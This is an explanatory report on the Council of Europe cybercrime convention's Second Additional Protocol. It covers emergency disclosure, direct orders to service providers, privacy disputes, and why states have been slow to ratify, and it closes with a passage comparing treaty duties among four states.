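### What counts as an emergency?

For Articles 9 and 10, an emergency is a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". The Council of Europe mentions hostage-taking, ongoing sexual abuse of a child, the hours after a terrorist attack when police need to know whether another is coming, and ransomware that cripples a hospital system. Past risks and purely financial losses do not qualify. Nor does an approaching trial date or the likely deletion of evidence, though either may be urgent. The drafters defined emergencies narrowly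 so that these requests could go ahead of older ones.

In an emergency, Article 9 lets investigators use the convention's round-the-clock contact points to request specified data that a provider abroad has stored. The data can include the content of messages, which Articles 6, 7 and 8 do not cover. The request must contain enough facts to show that there is an emergency and how the data relate to it. Some states may accept it by phone. Investigators do not need to make a formal request for mutual assistance first, although a state may require one afterwards for its records.

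Article 9 promises only a fast answer. The receiving state decides whether there is an emergency, and even if there is, it may decline to provide the data. If it declines, it must say so very quickly, along with any conditions on which it would agree and any other help that might be available. A state can also announce in advance that it will not use this channel for requests that seek only subscriber information, because such requests could overwhelm the contact points.

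Article 10 speeds up mutual legal assistance itself in emergencies. One state's central authority, the office that handles such requests, sends an emergency request to its counterpart. The receiving state must have someone reachable at any hour. Once its central authority is satisfied that the emergency is real and the request meets the usual requirements, it must respond as quickly as it can. The usual grounds for refusal still apply.

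The two articles overlap, and investigators can choose between them. Article 9 will often be quicker because it involves less paperwork and the contact points can sort out questions as they arise. Article 10 covers more than data held by companies, and courts may find it easier to authenticate evidence obtained through it. It may also be as quick as Article 9, or nearly as quick, where the two central authorities already work closely together.

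### Witnesses and joint teams

Many European states already used video hearings and joint investigation teams under other treaties before 2022. Articles 11 and 12 mostly fill gaps, because they apply only where the two states have no mutual assistance treaty or similar arrangement, or where both prefer the protocol's rules.

Under Article 11, a state can ask another, through their central authorities, to let it question a witness or expert by video. The state receiving the request can refuse, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, it must try to get the person to attend, and it may issue a summons if its law allows. Ideally, the prosecutor who knows the case asks the questions. An official in the witness's country steps in if something conflicts with local law. If that country has obliged the witness to tell the truth, it can punish them for lying. The receiving state may also allow a suspect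 to be questioned, and it may require extra safeguards. It pays most of the costs, but not experts' fees, interpretation or extraordinary expenses.

Article 12 lets authorities from two or more states form a joint team under an agreement that sets its purpose, duration and working rules. If the team needs a search in one of the countries, its members from that country can ask their own authorities to carry it out, without a request for mutual assistance. Unless the agreement says otherwise, the team may use shared evidence for the investigation covered by the agreement. Using it to investigate other crimes generally requires permission from the authorities that supplied it.

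No state has to take part in a joint investigation team, and if one declines, investigators have only the remaining tools. Article 12 also allows less formal joint investigations, case by case and on terms that both sides accept. States can use this option even if they have a mutual assistance treaty with each other.

### A ransomware case

Suppose attackers encrypt the files of a furniture maker in Hungary and demand payment. For negotiations, they leave an email address hosted by an American company. A Hungarian detective wants to know who opened the account, when and from where they used it, whom they wrote to, and what the messages contain. Hungary ratified the protocol in February 2026, but the United States has only signed it. For this example, assume that the protocol is in force for both countries and that neither has opted out of any of its tools.

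Under the old procedure, Hungary's contact point would ask its American counterpart to preserve the data while Hungarian officials prepared a request for mutual legal assistance, with the facts of the case and an English translation. American officials would check the request, obtain any court order their law required, serve the company and send back the results. The request could cover all three kinds of data, and by the T-CY's estimate the answer would take six months to two years.

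The traffic data would probably lead to a second account with another provider, so the detective would have to start again. By then, the second provider might have deleted its logs.

The detective could also write to the company and ask it to disclose the information voluntarily. In the T-CY's assessment, the United States said that foreign authorities could obtain non-content data directly if the provider agreed. The company might provide the account holder's name within days, or it might not provide anything.

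Under the protocol, the detective still asks for preservation on the first day, since none of the new tools freezes the data. To find out who opened the account, a Hungarian authority with the power to do so then sends the company an order under Article 7. The order is in English because the company handles American authorities' orders in that language. The company has thirty days to respond. The name on the account is probably false, but a payment card, a phone number or the internet address used to open the account may be more useful. If the company refuses, Hungary can turn the order into an Article 8 request, and the American authorities then have up to about 65 days to get the information.

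For the traffic data, the detective has to use Article 8 from the start. Hungary sends the order and a summary of the facts to the American authorities, who compel the company to produce the records. These arrive after about 90 days if the deadlines are used in full. They show when the account was active and which addresses it exchanged messages with. If they point to a second provider in a state that has joined the protocol, the detective can send that provider an Article 7 order the same week.

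The protocol has no tool for obtaining content outside an emergency, so Hungary has to make an ordinary request for mutual legal assistance to get the messages. It can send this request on the first day, alongside the others, but the protocol does nothing to speed up the answer. The protocol may help indirectly if enough requests for subscriber information move to Article 7 and free officials to deal with requests for content. The drafters hoped for this, but nobody can test it until states start using the protocol.

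The detective mainly gains time at the start of the investigation, when records are most likely to disappear. The size of the gain depends on what was possible before. An American company that already answers foreign police voluntarily may hand over a name no sooner than it does now, but the detective would have a clearer legal basis for asking and a way to follow up a refusal. The gain would be greater with a provider whose country's law had previously barred it from answering foreign police.

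Now suppose the victim is a hospital and the attack has shut down equipment that keeps patients alive. Hungary's contact point can use Article 9 to ask for the identity, traffic data and stored messages together, explaining how they could help end the danger. The American authorities could provide them without waiting for a formal request. Article 9 covers only data that already exist, so the authorities could not use it to obtain messages the attackers have yet to send. The emergency ends once the hospital has restored its systems and the patients are safe. If the detective then needs more of the attackers' messages to prove the case in court, Hungary has to ask for them through ordinary mutual legal assistance.

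## Why are the 2022 protocol's disclosure and privacy rules disputed?

The EU's privacy regulators and digital-rights groups objected to much of the Second Protocol, though the regulators accept that police need quicker access to evidence held abroad. The complaints concern who checks an order before a company answers it, what happens to the data afterwards, whether people can rely on safeguards in countries with weak courts, and how governments drafted the text.

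### Who checks an order before the company answers?

Suppose a government prosecutes the organiser of a peaceful march for "extremism", and its police want to know who runs the march's account with a company abroad. If they ask for mutual legal assistance, officials in the company's country read the facts of the case and can refuse. An order under Article 7 goes directly to the company and leaves out those facts, so the company can't tell whether the case is about a bombing or a peaceful march.

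In its comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked for judicial authorities in the company's country to also review orders as early as possible, with a duty to refuse them where there were grounds. It cited the EU's Court of Justice, which requires a court or an independent administrative body to review police access to communications data beforehand, except in urgent cases. It also wanted to preserve dual criminality, so that no state could use another's help to punish something the other state allows.

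The final text makes such checks optional by letting a state require notice, consultation and supervision for Article 7 orders. A notified authority gets the order at the same time as the company and can ask the investigators questions. In the march case, it could block the disclosure if its country's law makes help depend on dual criminality. Under Article 5, this test depends on the conduct, not on what each country calls the crime, so a country with its own law on extremism could still refuse to help punish a peaceful march.

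For example, a duty to consult would suit orders about journalists' accounts. Independent supervision provides a check in the country that sends the order. A government that regards any direct foreign order as an intrusion on its sovereignty can opt out of Article 7 altogether. Even if it doesn't, it keeps control of enforcement on its territory.

These answers have substance, but they leave gaps. Article 7 does not require a company to wait for a response from the authority that receives notice. Unless national law or a duty to consult delays the company, it can disclose the information before the authority instructs it not to. The authority also has only a power to refuse, whereas the EDPB wanted a duty. The supervision option allows supervision by a prosecutor, while the Court's formula is a court or an independent administrative body, and it is not clear that a prosecutor who is running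 the case is either.

The Court's formula may not apply to a customer's name and address, because the rulings mostly concern more revealing data. Internet addresses are a harder case because many providers give a customer a different address from one connection to the next, so finding out who had an address at a given time means searching connection records. The EDPB (2022) pointed out that EU law may treat such addresses as traffic data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), the Court allowed access to retained traffic data only for serious crime and after independent review, whereas Article 7 covers any crime.

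Wahl (2023), in *Council Frames Ratification of CoE E-evidence Treaty by EU Member States*, notes that only states can join the protocol, so the EU has told its members which options to choose. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2021) would have barred members from excluding any internet addresses. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent body that advises EU institutions on privacy, recommended the opposite. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising Member States to ratify* (2022) compromised by letting members exclude access numbers, except those that investigators need solely to identify a user. Members may also have a prosecutor or judge examine an order before the company answers it.

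That is a fairly small concession, since investigators use Article 7 mainly to identify people.

### What must the receiving state do with the data?

Article 14 sets data protection rules in fifteen paragraphs. When the Hungarian detective obtains the name and phone number behind a ransomware gang's email account, Hungary may use them for criminal investigations and proceedings, but not for an incompatible purpose. It must keep them accurate and secure, and may hold them only as long as necessary, with fixed retention periods or regular reviews. It must be able to show how officials used them in the case. Other Hungarian agencies that receive them must follow the same rules, and Hungary needs permission from an authority in the sending country before passing them to another state.

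The protocol requires safeguards against discrimination for sensitive information, such as data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or health. Officials may not make a seriously harmful decision about a person by computer alone, unless national law authorises it and the person can get a human to intervene. If a leak creates a significant risk of harm, the receiving state must tell the authorities that sent the data, and usually the person concerned. It may delay or omit the notice to those authorities if giving it could endanger national security.

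The account holder can ask for a copy of the data and have mistakes corrected, although Hungary may restrict access to protect an important public interest, such as an investigation. Each state must also provide remedies and have independent authorities that can investigate, hear complaints and order corrections.

In exchange, the sending state must accept these rules as sufficient under its own law on international transfers. It may attach conditions in a specific case but not general data protection conditions. It can stop transfers on privacy grounds only by suspending them, which requires substantial evidence that the other state is in systematic or material breach of Article 14, or that a material breach is imminent. It must normally give notice and attempt consultations first. If the breach endangers someone's life or safety, or threatens substantial harm to their reputation or finances,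 the sending state can suspend transfers at once and consult afterwards.

The EDPB objected that this amounts to presuming that every party protects data about as well as the EU does. It wanted sending states to be able to demand more safeguards or refuse. A good argument for the presumption is that officials would be back to negotiating every request if each state could add its own privacy conditions. But the threshold for suspension is high. A foreign government has little chance of gathering substantial evidence of breaches, which would mostly happen inside another country's police files.

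### When another agreement replaces Article 14

Two clauses let states apply rules other than the detailed ones in Article 14. Paragraph 1(b) covers states that are already bound by a comprehensive data protection agreement with each other, if it covers criminal investigations and satisfies both states' privacy laws. That agreement replaces Article 14's detailed rules unless the states agree otherwise. If they have no such agreement, paragraph 1(c) lets them agree to rely on "other agreements or arrangements".

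Paragraph 1(c) of Article 14 lets two governments replace the article's rules but sets no minimum standard for the substitute, so it could be weaker. The EDPB had asked for a requirement that any substitute protect people at least as well as the protocol.

The EU has closed this gap for its own members, which may use paragraph 1(c) only if the Commission has formally found the other country's protection adequate or if an agreement provides appropriate safeguards. The Commission's draft would also have accepted an "arrangement", but the Council removed that word and referred to provisions of EU law that call for a legally binding instrument.

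The United States is the most important case. In 2016 it and the EU concluded the Umbrella Agreement on data they exchange for law enforcement. EU members are to treat that agreement as covering exchanges between authorities under the protocol. It is not suited to transfers from a company directly to an American prosecutor, so the Commission proposed that it should cover those transfers only together with a further, more specific agreement. The proposal did not say which rules would apply without one. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for clarification, and the Council of the EU specified that the protocol's Article 14 applies until there is such an agreement.

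### Which of the regulators' requests did governments meet?

In February 2021, before any data protection rules were public, the EDPB's *Statement 02/2021 on new draft provisions of the second additional protocol* (2021) called for dedicated rules and prompt notice of serious data breaches. Article 14 now contains both. The EDPB commented on the draft of Article 14 that May. After the Council of Europe had adopted the protocol, the EDPS's *Opinion 1/2022 on the two Proposals for Council Decisions authorising Member States* (2022) addressed the EU's instructions to its members. The EDPB supported most of the opinion's points in a letter to the European Parliament, where it also expressed regret that the final text had left out many of its own recommendations.

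| Request | Protocol | EU instructions to members |
|---|---|---|
| A prosecutor, judge or independent authority issues or supervises Article 7 orders | Optional | Members must require it |
| A judicial or independent authority in the company's country takes part | Optional notice to an authority of the state's choice | Members must require notice of every order, but the authority need not be judicial |
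| Article 7 excludes internet addresses that count as traffic data | Optional, if disclosure would conflict with fundamental legal principles | Members may exclude some, but not those needed solely to identify a user |
| Substitute agreements protect data at least as well | No such rule in paragraph 1(c) | Members need an adequacy finding or an agreement with appropriate safeguards |
| Sending states can set general privacy conditions | Not allowed | No change |
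| The receiving state tells the sender before sharing data among its own agencies | Not required | No change |
| People can normally see their data free of charge | Charges allowed if reasonable | No change |
| Review of Article 14 begins when the protocol takes effect, with five parties | Begins once ten states have joined | No change |

The regulators obtained most of the changes they wanted where the EU could instruct its own members, but few of those that needed other countries' agreement. The instructions therefore help people whose data are held by a company in the EU, but do little for customers of a company in Chile, for example.

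Some officials viewed the rules more favorably. The committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, described the draft article as a compromise among very different legal systems and saw potential in having a separate article on the subject. The Council of the EU went further, saying in a statement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2023) that the protocol would ensure compliance with EU data protection standards.

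European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, argued that it was unclear whether the protocol was compatible with EU law, a question only the Court of Justice can settle. In its position paper, EDRi (2022) wanted governments to make sure before they ratified, since the Court might otherwise find a conflict after they had committed themselves. The European Parliament consented to ratification in January 2023 by 436 votes to 168, with 35 abstentions (European Parliament, *Convention on Cybercrime on enhanced co-operation and disclosure of electronic evidence*, 2023). The Council authorised it the next month.

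### Are domestic safeguards enough where courts are weak?

In a single sentence, Article 13 of the Council of Europe protocol makes the new powers subject to safeguards in each state's own law, which must provide for "the adequate protection of human rights and liberties". It refers to Article 15 of the convention and adds no standard of its own.

The European Data Protection Board asked the drafters to write proportionality into Article 13, but the drafters left it to the explanatory report, which says that each state applies the principle in line with its domestic law. This is reasonable between countries whose courts test police powers seriously, but it protects people less where judges approve whatever the police ask for.

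International human rights law fills this gap better in some countries than in others. As the EDPB noted, all the parties to the Budapest Convention in 2021 had joined the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. But several had joined neither Convention 108 nor the European Convention on Human Rights, so people there could not complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

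EDRi's *New Cybercrime Protocol* (2021) named the United States, Turkey, Morocco and Azerbaijan among the countries that could take part. The United States and Morocco have signed the protocol, but Turkey and Azerbaijan had not by September 2026. Of the four, only Turkey and Azerbaijan are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, so a state's treaty commitments are a poor guide to how well its courts work.

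Defenders can also point out that existing parties can veto invitations to join the convention, and that parties must periodically assess how the protocol is working. Article 14 requires independent oversight of personal data, and the EDPB considers the lack of an independent supervisory authority a serious enough breach to justify suspending transfers. But a state can suspend transfers only over breaches of Article 14. If another state's data protection office functions well but its criminal courts do not, the company's country has to object to that state's orders one at a time.

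Requiring a judge to supervise an order adds little if the concern is that the judge's court system is weak. Notifying the company's own country is the better safeguard here, because that country can act only on orders it sees. In countries that don't require notice, customers depend largely on the company's judgment.

### Who had a say in the drafting?

Governments negotiated the protocol in closed sessions, and the EDPB complained that the terms of reference gave data protection authorities no direct part in the drafting. Outsiders could comment on published drafts in six rounds of consultation. But the first complete draft, which included the first public version of Article 14, appeared only on 14 April 2021, with comments due by 2 May, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of full draft text of Second Additional Protocol to Budapest Convention* (2021). The EDPB said this left too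 little time for a thorough analysis and pointed out that Article 14 was the one provision published without its explanatory report, so regulators had to guess how the drafters meant it to work.

EDRi and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, organised a joint civil-society letter in that last round. The T-CY approved the text about six weeks after publishing the first complete draft. EDRi's *New Cybercrime Protocol will undermine our privacy* accused the committee of rushing the final steps, and EDRi's position paper said the final text did not include the changes civil society had proposed.

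The T-CY replied, according to Europe Diplomatic Magazine, that the draft took account of submissions from all six rounds and that the drafters had made further adjustments after meeting stakeholders on 6 May. The committee's chair, Cristina Schulman, said the protocol contained "strong data protection standards".

The two accounts can be partly checked, because the EDPB quoted passages from the April draft that it wanted changed. The final protocol keeps the ban on general privacy conditions and the rule that allows reasonable charges for access. It also still protects biometric data only if they are "considered sensitive in view of the risks involved", a phrase the EDPB thought would let a state decide that fingerprints were not sensitive. The adjustments the T-CY mentioned must therefore have been made to other passages.

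The groups could comment often, so saying they were shut out is an exaggeration. But they have a strong case on Article 14, because regulators and civil-society groups had called for data protection rules for years and then had less than three weeks to respond to them.

### What did the first four states choose?

Besides the opt-outs from Articles 7 and 8, the protocol allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit what they promise on behalf of their constituent states or provinces. Most of the other choices are declarations and notices. The four states that had ratified the protocol by September 2026 handled Article 7 in three ways.

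| State | Conditions on Article 7 orders to its companies | Choices on Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | None | Names its prosecution service as the competent authority |
| Japan | Does not apply Article 7 | Requests must come from a central authority or another agreed authority |
| Hungary | Judicial or other independent supervision, and notice to its Prosecutor General in every case | Needs extra supporting information, and investigators should normally try the company first |
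| Costa Rica | The same supervision, and notice to its Public Prosecution in every case | Same as Hungary, but requests must also come from a central or designated authority |

Japan's reservation gives no reason and, like reservations to the First Protocol, has no deadline for withdrawal. Foreign investigators can still use Article 8 to seek the identities of a Japanese company's customers.

Hungary had little choice about most of its conditions, which follow the EU's instructions almost word for word. The decision reproduced in EU Monitor's *Authorisation of Member States to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2023) requires the 21 other EU members that have signed the protocol to make the same declarations when they ratify, if they did not do so on signing. Costa Rica was free to decide and chose nearly the same conditions. It also gave its prosecutors every supervisory role, including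 receiving reports of data leaks, a task Hungary assigned to its data protection authority.

Once the protocol is in force, a Serbian order to a Hungarian company will need independent supervision and notice to Hungarian prosecutors, but Serbia requires neither for a Hungarian order to a Serbian company. Serbia can still ask for notice, since the protocol allows that at any time. It could have required supervision only when it signed or ratified the protocol.

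Every party must let domain-name companies answer foreign requests, give effect to orders for subscriber information under Article 8 unless it has grounds to refuse, and keep the emergency channels open. No state can make a reservation to Article 13 or 14, although another agreement may replace most of Article 14 between particular states. Parties therefore share a quicker form of co-operation between governments and a basic set of privacy rules. Direct orders to companies are the most disputed part of the protocol, and the obligations on them vary most between parties.

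Article 7 could still cover most of Europe, because the EU has forbidden its members to opt out of it. But much of its effect depends on the United States, where many of the largest service providers are based. The United States signed the protocol in 2022 without a reservation, but it can still make one when it ratifies. If it excluded Article 7, as Japan did, European police could not use the protocol to send orders directly to the companies they most often need to reach. If it used the federal reservation instead, other countries could block direct orders from state police in Texas, for example, unless the federal government forwarded them or confirmed that Texas applied the protocol's rules.

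## Why have fewer states joined the protocols than the convention?

The First Protocol gained parties steadily in Europe but very few elsewhere. Well over half of the convention's parties signed the Second Protocol, but only four have ratified it, so it is still not in force.

### How many states have joined each treaty?

The figures below are for 2 June 2026, when the Council of Europe published the status of all three treaties for a meeting of the T-CY.

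| | Convention | First Protocol | Second Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 28 January 2003 | 12 May 2022 |
| Ratifications needed | Five, including three Council of Europe members | Five | Five |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | 1 March 2006 | Not in force |
| Signed but not ratified | 2 | 9 | 48 |
| Parties | 82 | 38 | 4 |
| Parties as a share of the convention's | 100% | 46% | 5% |

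Only Serbia had joined both protocols, so 41 of the 82 parties had joined neither. Two more states have joined the convention since June, which lowers both percentages slightly.

On 19 November 2026, the Council of Europe still listed 52 signatures and four ratifications for the Second Protocol, with Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica having ratified it. *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a Council of Europe leaflet dated July, gives a lower number of ratifications because it leaves out Costa Rica.

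Moldova is the state most likely to ratify fifth. Its government approved the ratification in June 2026, and parliament had voted for it by late August, according to *Republica Moldova va beneficia de acces mai rapid la probe electronice*, a report by the state news agency Moldpres. But a ratification counts only once the state has deposited it in Strasbourg. If Moldova deposited its document in December 2026, the protocol would take effect on 1 April 2027, after the usual three-month wait.

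### How long did the ratifications take?

The table below gives the time from each protocol's opening to each of its first five ratifications, rounded to the nearest month. The dates for the First Protocol come from the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

| Ratification | First Protocol | Second Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First | Slovenia, 1 year 7 months | Serbia, 9 months |
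| Second | Albania, 1 year 10 months | Japan, 1 year 3 months |
| Third | Denmark, 2 years 5 months | Hungary, 3 years 9 months |
| Fourth | Cyprus, 2 years 5 months | Costa Rica, 3 years 11 months |
| Fifth | North Macedonia, 2 years 10 months | None after 4 years 6 months |

The convention reached its fifth ratification a little faster than the First Protocol did. It took effect in July 2004, so the fifth ratification came in March of that year, about two years and four months after the convention opened for signature.

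The Second Protocol started faster than the First but then went two and a half years without a ratification. According to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*, the convention had 11 parties at the end of 2005, when it was just over four years old. The First Protocol also had 11 at that age, while the Second had four.

The First Protocol fell further behind the convention after its early years. At the end of 2010, it had 18 parties to the convention's 30, or 60%. The share was about half at the end of both 2015 and 2021, and it has fallen since.

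The Second Protocol collected more signatures in less than four years than the First Protocol has in more than twenty. Thirty states signed it in 2022, 13 in 2023, five in 2024 and four in 2025, and none had signed in 2026 by mid-November. But a signature on the opening day, when governments send ministers to a ceremony, is a poor guide to when a state will ratify. Of the 22 states that signed the Second Protocol that day, only Serbia and Japan had ratified it four and a half years later. Eleven states signed the First Protocol on its opening day, and only Armenia and France had ratified it after the same length of time.

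### Why is the First Protocol mostly European?

The Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists 45 of the organisation's members and 37 other states. Of the members, 33 have joined the First Protocol, but of the other states only Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal have. The share of convention parties that had joined the protocol fell as the convention spread beyond Europe, because most of the newcomers did not join the protocol.

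Procedure can't be the obstacle, because a party to the convention can join either protocol without another invitation, as the Council of Europe tells governments that are considering membership. Yet of the 14 states that joined the convention between December 2023 and May 2026, only Benin and Rwanda have also joined the First Protocol, each on the day it joined the convention. Fiji and Sierra Leone signed the Second Protocol instead, and the other ten signed neither.

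The United States did not join because of a constitutional conflict, having objected on free-speech grounds. Similar conflicts may explain a few other absences, but they seem very unlikely to explain those of the remaining 31 states outside Europe. Paraguay joined, but Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru did not, and it would be surprising if all four had constitutions that rule out the protocol even with its opt-outs.

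Those four countries did sign the Second Protocol, as did 13 other states outside the Council of Europe. Of these 17, only Morocco and Paraguay are parties to the First. Governments outside Europe were therefore willing to consider a protocol, but they were more interested in one that would help their police get evidence. The First Protocol requires a state to legislate on speech, which is rarely easy, and the main benefit in return is help from 38 states, nearly all of them far away, in prosecuting racist material.

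Constitutional conflict is a weaker explanation inside Europe. Twelve Council of Europe members belong to the convention but not to the First Protocol, and six of them are in the EU: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Italy. Since 2010, EU law has required all six to punish public incitement to racial hatred or violence. That requirement is close to the part of the protocol that no state can opt out of, so they would have to change their laws fairly little to join.

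The membership figures don't support overlap with EU law as a general explanation for why states haven't joined the First Protocol. Twenty of the 26 EU members in the convention have joined it, or 77%, compared with 13 of the 19 other European parties, or 68%. Thirteen of those 20 EU members ratified it after the EU adopted its framework decision in November 2008. Some governments may see no reason to use parliamentary time on a protocol that adds little to EU law, but the overlap also makes joining easier, and for most members that seems to have mattered at least as much.

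The need to change domestic law slows some states down. In February 2023 the Council of Europe held a webinar on the protocol, partly about the domestic law problems states face when they consider joining. The 33 states that both signed and ratified the protocol took a median of about three and a half years between the two steps. Norway signed and ratified on the same day in 2008 because its expert committee had already compared the protocol with Norwegian law.

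But legal work can't account for the longest delays, because drafting a few speech offences doesn't take two decades. Sweden took 18 years to ratify after signing, Iceland 19 and Malta 22. Austria, Belgium and Estonia signed in January 2003 and still haven't ratified. These governments were probably in no hurry.

Iceland's timing supports this. It signed the protocol in 2003 but did not deposit its ratification until 30 January 2023, the first day of a conference for the protocol's twentieth anniversary. Iceland held the rotating presidency of the Committee of Ministers at the time, and it would have been awkward to preside over the anniversary without having joined the protocol.

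### Why have so few signatories ratified the Second Protocol?

The Second Protocol requires more legal and administrative work. A state has to ensure that its companies can lawfully answer foreign investigators, give its officials the power to carry out foreign orders, and have an independent authority that oversees what happens to the data. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, an article from a civil society project, reports that between 30 and 40 countries have been reforming their laws in line with the protocol since it opened. Only two had ratified it by December 2025.

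This is the best evidence that domestic law is holding ratification back, since it suggests that many governments are preparing before they commit. It is not conclusive, because some of those countries may be copying the protocol's tools into national law with no plan to join, as many states have done with the convention. The legal work also need not take years, since Serbia ratified nine months after the protocol opened for signature. Japan may have avoided some of that work by opting out of direct orders to its companies under Article 7.

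#### The EU's permission

EU members also needed the EU's permission to join. They can't accept treaty obligations on their own if these might affect common EU rules, and the protocol touches EU law on data protection and criminal evidence. The EU would normally join such a treaty itself, but only states can join this one, so the members had to join on its behalf.

EU member states could sign the Second Additional Protocol from the day it opened, and 13 did so that day, but the Council of the EU gave them permission to ratify it only in February 2023. This delayed them by nine months at most. The first state to ratify, Serbia, did so that same month, although it is outside the EU and needed no permission.

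After the Council's authorisation, Malta and Hungary signed the protocol in June 2023, Czechia in 2024 and Latvia in 2025. No EU member ratified it until Hungary did on 5 February 2026, almost exactly three years after the authorisation, and Hungary is still the only one of the 22 EU signatories to have done so. The Council's decision had removed a legal barrier, but each government still had to adapt its own law and take the protocol through parliament. Denmark, Cyprus, Poland and Slovakia belong to the convention but haven't signed the protocol.

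#### Other agreements that do similar work

Some states may see little need for the protocol. EU rules adopted in 2023 let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce evidence, including message content, which goes further than Article 7. Agreements with the United States let British and Australian police send orders directly to American companies. Britain has not ratified the protocol, and Australia has not signed it.

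These cases fit the explanation, but there aren't many of them. The EU rules don't help a French detective who needs records from a company in Chile or Japan, and much of the protocol's appeal to EU members is that it covers countries with which they have no other agreement. Most signatories outside the EU have neither the EU's rules nor an agreement with the United States like Britain's. If such alternatives were the main cause of delay, these states should have ratified much faster than EU members. Three of the 30 signatories outside the EU have ratified, compared with one of the 22 in the EU, but these numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

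#### The UN convention

The United Nations has its own cybercrime convention, which some people regard as a rival to Budapest. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. In April 2026, Vietnam became the third state to ratify it, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). The number was still three in September, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, an article by FIRE, an American free-speech group that opposes the treaty.

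The UN convention cannot be the original cause, because the First Protocol had been open for more than 22 years, and the Second for more than three, when the UN convention opened. It might still be diverting attention from the protocols now. No state has signed the Second Protocol since Bosnia and Herzegovina did in November 2025, a month after the UN convention opened in Hanoi. But signatures had been declining since 2023, and two of the Second Protocol's four ratifications came after the UN convention opened.

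Governments also don't treat the treaties as alternatives. Britain, France and Canada have signed both the UN convention and the Second Protocol. Kazakhstan's parliament approved the UN convention only weeks after the country joined Budapest, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*. A ministry with few treaty lawyers might well have to choose which treaty to work on first, especially as some governments already want to add a protocol to the UN convention, as *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports. This could plausibly delay some states in joining the Second Protocol over the next few years, but it doesn't explain much about the last four.

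#### Waiting for the others

Governments also have a reason to delay ratifying the Second Protocol. A state that ratifies early has to change its law and train its officials, but it can use the new tools only with other parties. At present these are Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica, where few investigators find the data they need. Investigators are much more likely to need data from an American company, and the United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. If every government waits for the countries whose companies hold the data, ratifications will come slowly, even though nearly all governments want the treaty to work.

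The convention had a similar problem, since its first 11 parties included neither the United States nor any of Europe's largest countries. It still took effect in under three years. One difference is that the convention gave its early parties a ready-made set of offences and police powers to use at home, at a time when many countries had none. By contrast, most of the Second Protocol's benefits depend on other states joining.

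Moldova has a further motive. Its interior minister stressed quicker access to evidence when she presented the ratification, but the arguments for it also included the country's path towards Europe, according to Point.md's *Moldova va primi instrumente suplimentare pentru combaterea criminalității cibernetice*. Moldova and Serbia are both candidates for EU membership, and ratifying a treaty that the EU supports is a fairly easy way for a candidate to show that it is serious about joining, whether or not its police can use the treaty soon. States that are already members, or don't want to be, lack that incentive.

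The membership lists suggest that fewer states have joined the protocols mainly because joining takes legal preparation and is not urgent. Waiting makes both problems worse. A government can postpone the legal work when finishing it would bring no immediate benefit.

### What have the Council of Europe's efforts achieved?

The Council of Europe supports ratification through its cybercrime office in Bucharest. For EU members it works mainly through CyberSPEX, a joint project with the EU on the Second Protocol. Another project, GLACY-e, helps countries elsewhere, including with implementation and ratification (Council of Europe, *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*, 2026).

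In May 2026, CyberSPEX held a workshop in Bucharest on using the round-the-clock contact points for the protocol. In June it supported a third consultation with civil society and service providers, following those in December 2024 and November 2025. In September it trained Hungarian prosecutors and introduced a model training course to a network of European cybercrime prosecutors. According to the Council of Europe, 150 Italian judges and prosecutors attended a three-day course in Milan, ending on 2 October, that covered both the protocol and the EU's own evidence rules.

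Italy hasn't ratified the protocol, so those judges and prosecutors can't use it yet. Hungary's prosecutors were trained seven months after Hungary ratified it. Courses like these should help people use the protocol properly once it is in force. They may also make a justice ministry less nervous about ratifying, though they don't put a bill before parliament.

Hungary's ratification is the only one by an EU member during the project. The Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026) announces it and mentions the project's support for states, but does not say that the support led to the ratification. The 30 to 40 countries that have been reforming their laws may be a better sign of progress, although the Council of Europe's projects are only one of several possible reasons for those reforms.

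Its campaign for the First Protocol may have done slightly better. It held two webinars and the anniversary conference between December 2022 and February 2023, and published the good-practice study that December. Five states joined between January 2023 and June 2025: Iceland, Slovakia, Benin, Rwanda and Malta. Only Sweden had joined in the nearly four years before. But Benin and Rwanda were joining the convention anyway, and no state has joined the protocol since Malta.

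Public events seem to encourage states to sign or join each of the three treaties. On 20 June 2024 Benin, Fiji and Kiribati joined the convention, Benin joined the First Protocol, and Czechia and Sierra Leone signed the Second. Kazakhstan handed over its ratification of the convention at a ceremony during the Council of Europe's Octopus conference in October 2026, only days after its president signed the law, according to Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026). A scheduled event can prompt a government to act sooner if it has finished its legal work, but has little effect on governments that haven't started that work.

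### Which duties hold between four states?

Brazil has joined only the convention. Slovakia has also joined the First Protocol, Japan has ratified the Second, and Serbia has accepted all three treaties. This comparison assumes that the Second Protocol is in force.

Under the convention and its protocols, Slovakia and Serbia must make it a crime to publish a public web page that urges violence against Roma, since no opt-out covers advocacy of racial violence. Brazil and Japan have no such duty, although their own laws may punish publishing such a page.

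| Pair | Treaties that apply between them | Which must punish the page? | Treaty deadline for identifying the account holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Slovakia | Convention | Slovakia | None |
| Brazil and Japan | Convention | Neither | None |
| Brazil and Serbia | Convention | Serbia | None |
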